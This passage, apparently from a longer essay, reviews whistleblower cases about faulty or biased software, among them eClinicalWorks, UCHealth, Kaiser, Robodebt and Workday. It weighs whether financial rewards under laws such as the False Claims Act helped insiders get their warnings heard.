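The federal government was then paying doctors to adopt records software, but only if an approved body had certified it. To be certified, the software had to be able to look up any standardised drug code in a complete database. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks typed in only the 16 codes the test required. The government also alleged that the software kept an inaccurate log of what users did and sometimes failed to check whether a patient's drugs would interact.

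The government joined Delaney's case. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, three of its founders and three other employees agreed to pay $155 million, and Delaney received about $30 million. For five years the company also had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated versions of its software for free, and pay an independent organisation to review the software's quality. MedCity News (2017) reported that the company denied wrongdoing.

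Delaney worked for a customer, so he could see how the software behaved but probably not how the company had passed the test. The allegation about the 16 codes comes from the government's complaint, and investigators may well have found the evidence for it themselves. That is encouraging for the recruiter, who knows only that the hiring tool selects few women.

James Glenn, a security consultant at a Danish partner of the network-equipment company Cisco, sent Cisco a detailed report on flaws that he believed would let hackers into its video surveillance system. His employer fired him in 2009. In 2011 he sued under the False Claims Act and similar state laws. The case stayed secret until it settled eight years later (Reuters, 2019). Cisco agreed to pay $2.6 million to the federal government and up to $6 million to states and local bodies. Glenn's share was up to $1.6 million, according to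 his lawyers, Phillips & Cohen (2019), and Cisco replaced the product.

Glenn received his reward ten years after he lost his job. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the $1.6 million was worth about $980,000 in 2009, or roughly $650,000 if his lawyers took a third. That is only slightly more than the $600,000 loss assumed for the engineer, and Glenn could not have known in 2009 that he would win.

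Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, sued the company in September 2023, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025). The government alleged that Illumina had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software while falsely claiming that the software met recognised security standards. Illumina settled for $9.8 million in July 2025, less than two years after Lenore sued, and she received $1.9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. None of the allegations the department announced involved an actual break-in. Lenore had managed products that were already on sale, so she could probably see both the state of the software and what the company told buyers about it.

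### The Hyundai award

Whistleblowers can be rewarded for reporting dangerous cars even if the government hasn't bought any. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, a South Korean engineer at Hyundai, flew to Washington with an internal report from the company's quality-control team (Posky, *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*, 2021). His lawyers said he had shown that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a flaw that made engines seize and catch fire (Axios, *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower*, 2021).

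In 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, found that the two companies had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the defects. The penalties totalled $210 million, but only $81 million was paid to the government in cash. NHTSA awarded its informant more than $24 million, the legal maximum of 30 per cent of the cash. The same percentage of the full $210 million would have been $63 million.

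The fault was in the engine, not in any software. But the law rewards information about safety defects generally, so it could also help an engineer who knew that a car's automatic braking often failed to recognise pedestrians in wheelchairs. If the carmaker had hidden the problem or delayed a recall, she could report the algorithm's systematic error without having to show that an investor was misled or a government contract was involved. No regulator has similar powers to order a recall of the hiring tool and pay the person whose report prompted it.

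### Software that inflates medical bills

Timothy Sanders, a specialist in medical billing codes at the Colorado hospital group UCHealth, reported a rule as simple as the hiring tool's rule about gaps in employment. American hospitals bill an emergency visit under one of five codes, and the highest is for visits that use the most resources. UCHealth's system automatically chose the highest code whenever staff had checked a patient's vital signs more times than the number of hours the patient was there, except in visits of less than an hour. A patient who waited three hours with a sprained ankle and had his pulse and blood pressure taken four times would therefore get the same bill as someone with a heart attack.

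Other coding staff had allegedly complained about the rule, but UCHealth kept it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024). Sanders sued in 2021. The Department of Justice's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing* reports that UCHealth paid $23 million in 2024 and that Sanders received $3.91 million.

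This case shows that a reward can work for reporting a rule inside an automated system, even without a dramatic lie. But Sanders could compare the rule with published standards for each code, whereas no published standard limits how many points a hiring tool may take off for a year out of work.

The largest of these settlements involved Kaiser Permanente, a health care group that runs private Medicare plans. The government pays such plans a fixed monthly amount for each member, with more for sicker members. If the basic payment is $1,000 and a new diagnosis raises a member's risk score from 1.0 to 1.3, the plan gets another $300 a month, whether or not it provides more treatment.

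The government alleged that Kaiser used algorithms and human reviewers to search old records for extra diagnoses, then pressed doctors to add them, sometimes more than a year after the patient's visit. Kaiser's doctors and compliance auditors had raised concerns. In January 2026, Kaiser agreed to pay $556 million. Two former employees, Ronda Osinek and James Taylor, are to receive $95 million of that (Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*). Osinek filed her suit in 2013.

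The algorithms only suggested diagnoses. The alleged fraud was adding those diagnoses to visits where nobody had discussed them, and a doctor could recognise that without understanding any code. More cases like this may follow, because in February 2026 the federal health department's inspector general described AI-generated prompts to doctors as potentially abusive, according to Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026).

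### The Kaiser insider who got nothing

Jeffrey Mazik, who had worked in Kaiser's national compliance office, made allegations that concerned software more directly. He alleged that the company bought fraud-detection programs, set them to minimum capacity and disabled key features so that they would miss false diagnoses from outside doctors. Kaiser fired him in 2017, and he sued two years later. The government twice declined to join the suit.

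After the $556 million settlement, Mazik asked for 8 per cent of it, or $44.48 million. Judge Edward Chen denied the request (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Third Party Mazik's Motion for Share of Settlement Proceeds*, 2026). The settlement concerned diagnoses by Kaiser's own doctors, while Mazik's suit was about outside doctors and the detection software. Mazik had earlier stressed those differences to keep his suit going. He appealed two days after the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Kaiser Employee Denied Share of $556 Million Fraud Settlement*, 2026). He also asked another judge to pause his own suit in the meantime (Mazik, *Notice of Motion and Modified Motion for a Stay*, 2026).

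The Act's first-to-file rule worked against Mazik. Once someone has brought a qui tam suit, nobody except the government may bring a related one based on the same facts. A later whistleblower therefore has to show that his facts are different, but if they are too different, he has no claim to the first suit's settlement. The rule sensibly stops latecomers from copying a suit, but it works badly for harms that several insiders each partly understand. If the recruiter sued over the hiring tool's results and the engineer later sued over the rule that caused them, a court might dismiss the engineer's suit, so they would do better to sue together.

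### Bills that reveal themselves

The government doesn't always need an insider. Vohra, a company that treats wounds, paid $45 million in 2025 over allegations that its software billed Medicare for the more expensive surgical procedure no matter which one the doctor had performed, and created false records to match (Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and Its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*). Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026) notes that the government brought the case without a relator.

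Medicare receives every bill, so its analysts can find a company that hardly ever charges for the cheaper procedure. They had also flagged UCHealth for its unusual use of the highest emergency code. In another case, an analysis by a new federal data centre led prosecutors to open an investigation within five days, according to Snell & Wilmer. Nobody collects a comparable national record of who applies for jobs and who gets an interview. Insiders could therefore be more valuable for exposing biased hiring tools than for exposing inflated bills, even though the rewards are for reporting the bills.

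### Software that refuses care

An algorithm that wrongly refuses treatment harms patients more directly than one that overcharges Medicare, but insiders who report it are less likely to earn a reward. If a private Medicare plan receives $1,000 a month for a member and its software refuses her $9,000 of nursing care, the plan keeps the $9,000 without sending the government an inflated bill.

A relator could argue that the plan unlawfully kept money meant for care, a theory Snell & Wilmer calls "largely untested" for AI. Federal rules offer a firmer starting point because they require a doctor or another qualified professional to review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. A nurse who could show that the plan refused thousands of requests without anyone opening the files would have evidence of a clear breach, but she would still have to connect it to a false claim for payment.

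Two earlier suits suggest that outcomes can be uncertain. In Georgetown Law's *United States ex rel. Nezda v. American Imaging Management, Inc. et al*, a former employee alleged that a company reviewing requests for Medicare plans had agreed to refuse necessary care at set rates to meet the insurers' savings goals. The case settled for $13 million in 2022. Former employees of another reviewing company, eviCore, alleged that it automatically approved hundreds of procedures a day, partly with AI, and so never did the reviews it was paid for. They appealed after a judgment in 2022. Georgetown Law's *SW Challenger, LLC v. eviCore Healthcare MSI, LLC* lists nothing after the appeal ended in 2023, so they probably lost.

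In the best-known current case about coverage refusals, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that a tool called nH Predict overrode doctors and cut off nursing care too early. UnitedHealth disputes this. A judge has since ordered the company to produce a wide range of documents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. An insider might have supplied some of those documents when the suit began.

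### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen had the chance of a reward and unusually good evidence. In her 2021 complaints to the SEC, she argued that Facebook had misled investors about the harm its products did, including how its ranking system spread divisive posts and how Instagram affected some teenagers. She supported the complaints with the company's own research, which Facebook said she had misrepresented.

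Haugen could conceivably have received a large award. Facebook had paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 over misleading statements about the misuse of its users' data, and a whistleblower's share of a sanction that size would be between $10 million and $30 million. But no SEC case based on her complaints had become public by early December 2026. The obstacle may have been that the SEC would have to show that a false statement mattered to investors, and proof that Instagram made some teenagers unhappy would not be enough.

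Publicity worked faster. Within weeks of the first newspaper articles based on Haugen's documents, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram, and she testified to the Senate soon after.

Money may still have mattered, though not as a reward. Unlike most insiders, Haugen had money to fall back on. She told the New York Times that she could manage for the foreseeable future because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time.

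### Warnings that governments ignored

In 2019 Arizona passed a law that let some people convicted of drug offences leave prison earlier if they completed a programme. They could earn three days of credit for every seven they served, instead of one for every six. On a 1,000-day sentence, that moves release from about day 857 to day 700. The prison department's new software could not identify who qualified or calculate their new release dates.

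Employees told managers about the fault for more than a year, then went anonymously to KJZZ, a Phoenix radio station, with internal documents. KJZZ reported in February 2021 that hundreds of people might be in prison longer than they should be. The department acknowledged that the software could not do the calculation and said staff were doing it by hand. No reward was available to the employees who came forward, and it is not obvious who would have paid one, since the state had bought the software, operated it and held the prisoners.

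The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. It chose which claims to check using a self-learning system whose inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, reviewed the treatment of one group of parents. She advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo did not become public until 2020. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

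Palmen's memo was about how officials had treated the parents, not about the algorithm, so her case is an example of an ignored warning rather than of an insider exposing a biased model. The Dutch case is also unusual because a regulator eventually penalised discrimination in an automated system. In 2021 the data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. If the Netherlands had paid whistleblowers 20 per cent of such fines, an insider would have received €550,000.

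Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude calculation instead of machine learning. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income in the second half. The system would average her income to A$1,000 for every fortnight and calculate that she owed money.

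Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this method would be unlawful without new legislation. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, told senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was treating people unfairly. The scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded a court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, later detailed how officials had disregarded the warnings.

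### The applicant who sued Workday

The case against Workday was also brought by someone who said the software had harmed him, a job applicant named Derek Mobley. He knew his qualifications and that his applications kept failing. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. He did not know his score, how the software calculated it or how other applicants had fared.

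Mobley sued in February 2023, and more than two years passed before the judge let other older applicants join his age claim. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, so the number of people affected could be very large. The judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the software discriminates.

A Workday engineer might have shown much earlier which features affected the scores, or might have shown that Mobley's suspicion was wrong. But Mobley has already persuaded a federal court to treat a software vendor as potentially liable for screening applicants on employers' behalf, which no insider's report had done. The ruling could also help later whistleblowers by making it clearer that the vendor's conduct can break the law.

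### Was money what was missing?

| Case | Who raised it | Law or channel | Payment to that person | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | Customer's technician | False Claims Act | About $30 million | Outside oversight and free software updates |
| Cisco | Partner company's consultant | False Claims Act and state laws | Up to $1.6 million | Cisco replaced the product |
| Illumina | Former director | False Claims Act | $1.9 million | $9.8 million settlement |
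| Hyundai and Kia | Engineer | Vehicle-safety law | Over $24 million | Penalties over late recalls |
| UCHealth | Billing-code specialist | False Claims Act | $3.91 million | $23 million settlement |
| Kaiser, added diagnoses | Two former employees | False Claims Act | $95 million between them | $556 million settlement |
| Kaiser, detection software | Compliance employee | False Claims Act | None so far | Appeal over his share |
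| Facebook | Former product manager | SEC, Congress and the press | Possible, but none known | Hearings and a paused product |
| Arizona prisons | Prison staff | Managers, then a radio station | No reward available | Staff calculated dates by hand |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Government lawyer | Internal memo | No reward available | No action for years, then a political scandal |
| Robodebt | Compliance officer and lawyers | Internal advice and warnings | No reward available | Scheme ran until a court case |
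| Workday | Rejected applicant | Discrimination law | Compensation only, if he wins | Nationwide age claim |

In the three government scandals, employees noticed the problem and told their managers without being paid to do so. But they had nobody outside the organisation who was required to consider the warning and could stop the system.

The rewarded insiders often met the same indifference at first. Delaney said senior city officials showed no interest in his detailed warnings, according to MedCity News. Glenn was dismissed after making his report, and complaints from UCHealth's coding staff changed nothing. The False Claims Act gave these insiders another chance because it required the Justice Department to examine their evidence and decide whether to join the case. The prospect of a share of the money also gave lawyers a reason to take the case. So the reward may have mattered as much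 for getting insiders a serious hearing as for persuading them to speak.

A reward might still have helped in the government cases. Palmen's memo stayed inside the tax authority for three years, and the Arizona employees waited more than a year before they went to a journalist. Some of their colleagues might have reported sooner to an independent regulator that paid for information. But unless the regulator could have ordered the department to stop, it would have paid for another warning that the department ignored.

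These cases can't show how much difference the rewards made. In most of the rewarded cases the government had lost money, whereas in the three scandals the government itself ran the faulty system. That difference alone could explain why officials pursued the rewarded cases and resisted the scandals. A fair test would compare similar insiders with similar evidence, some offered a reward and some not, and these cases don't allow even a rough version of that comparison.

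These cases are also a selected sample. Settlements and political scandals attract much more publicity than failed suits, and insiders who stay silent leave no record. Mazik's failed suit is well known mainly because he asked for a share of someone else's settlement. The companies that settled did so without any court finding them liable, so even the successful cases don't establish that every allegation was true.

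The rewarded cases do support the narrower conclusion that insiders can earn a reward for reporting software when they can point to a false bill, a false certificate or a false report to a regulator. Sanders could point to a billing standard, and Kim could point to the carmaker's duty to recall defective cars. None of the rewarded insiders had to prove that a system treated one group of people unfairly, as an insider reporting the hiring tool would.
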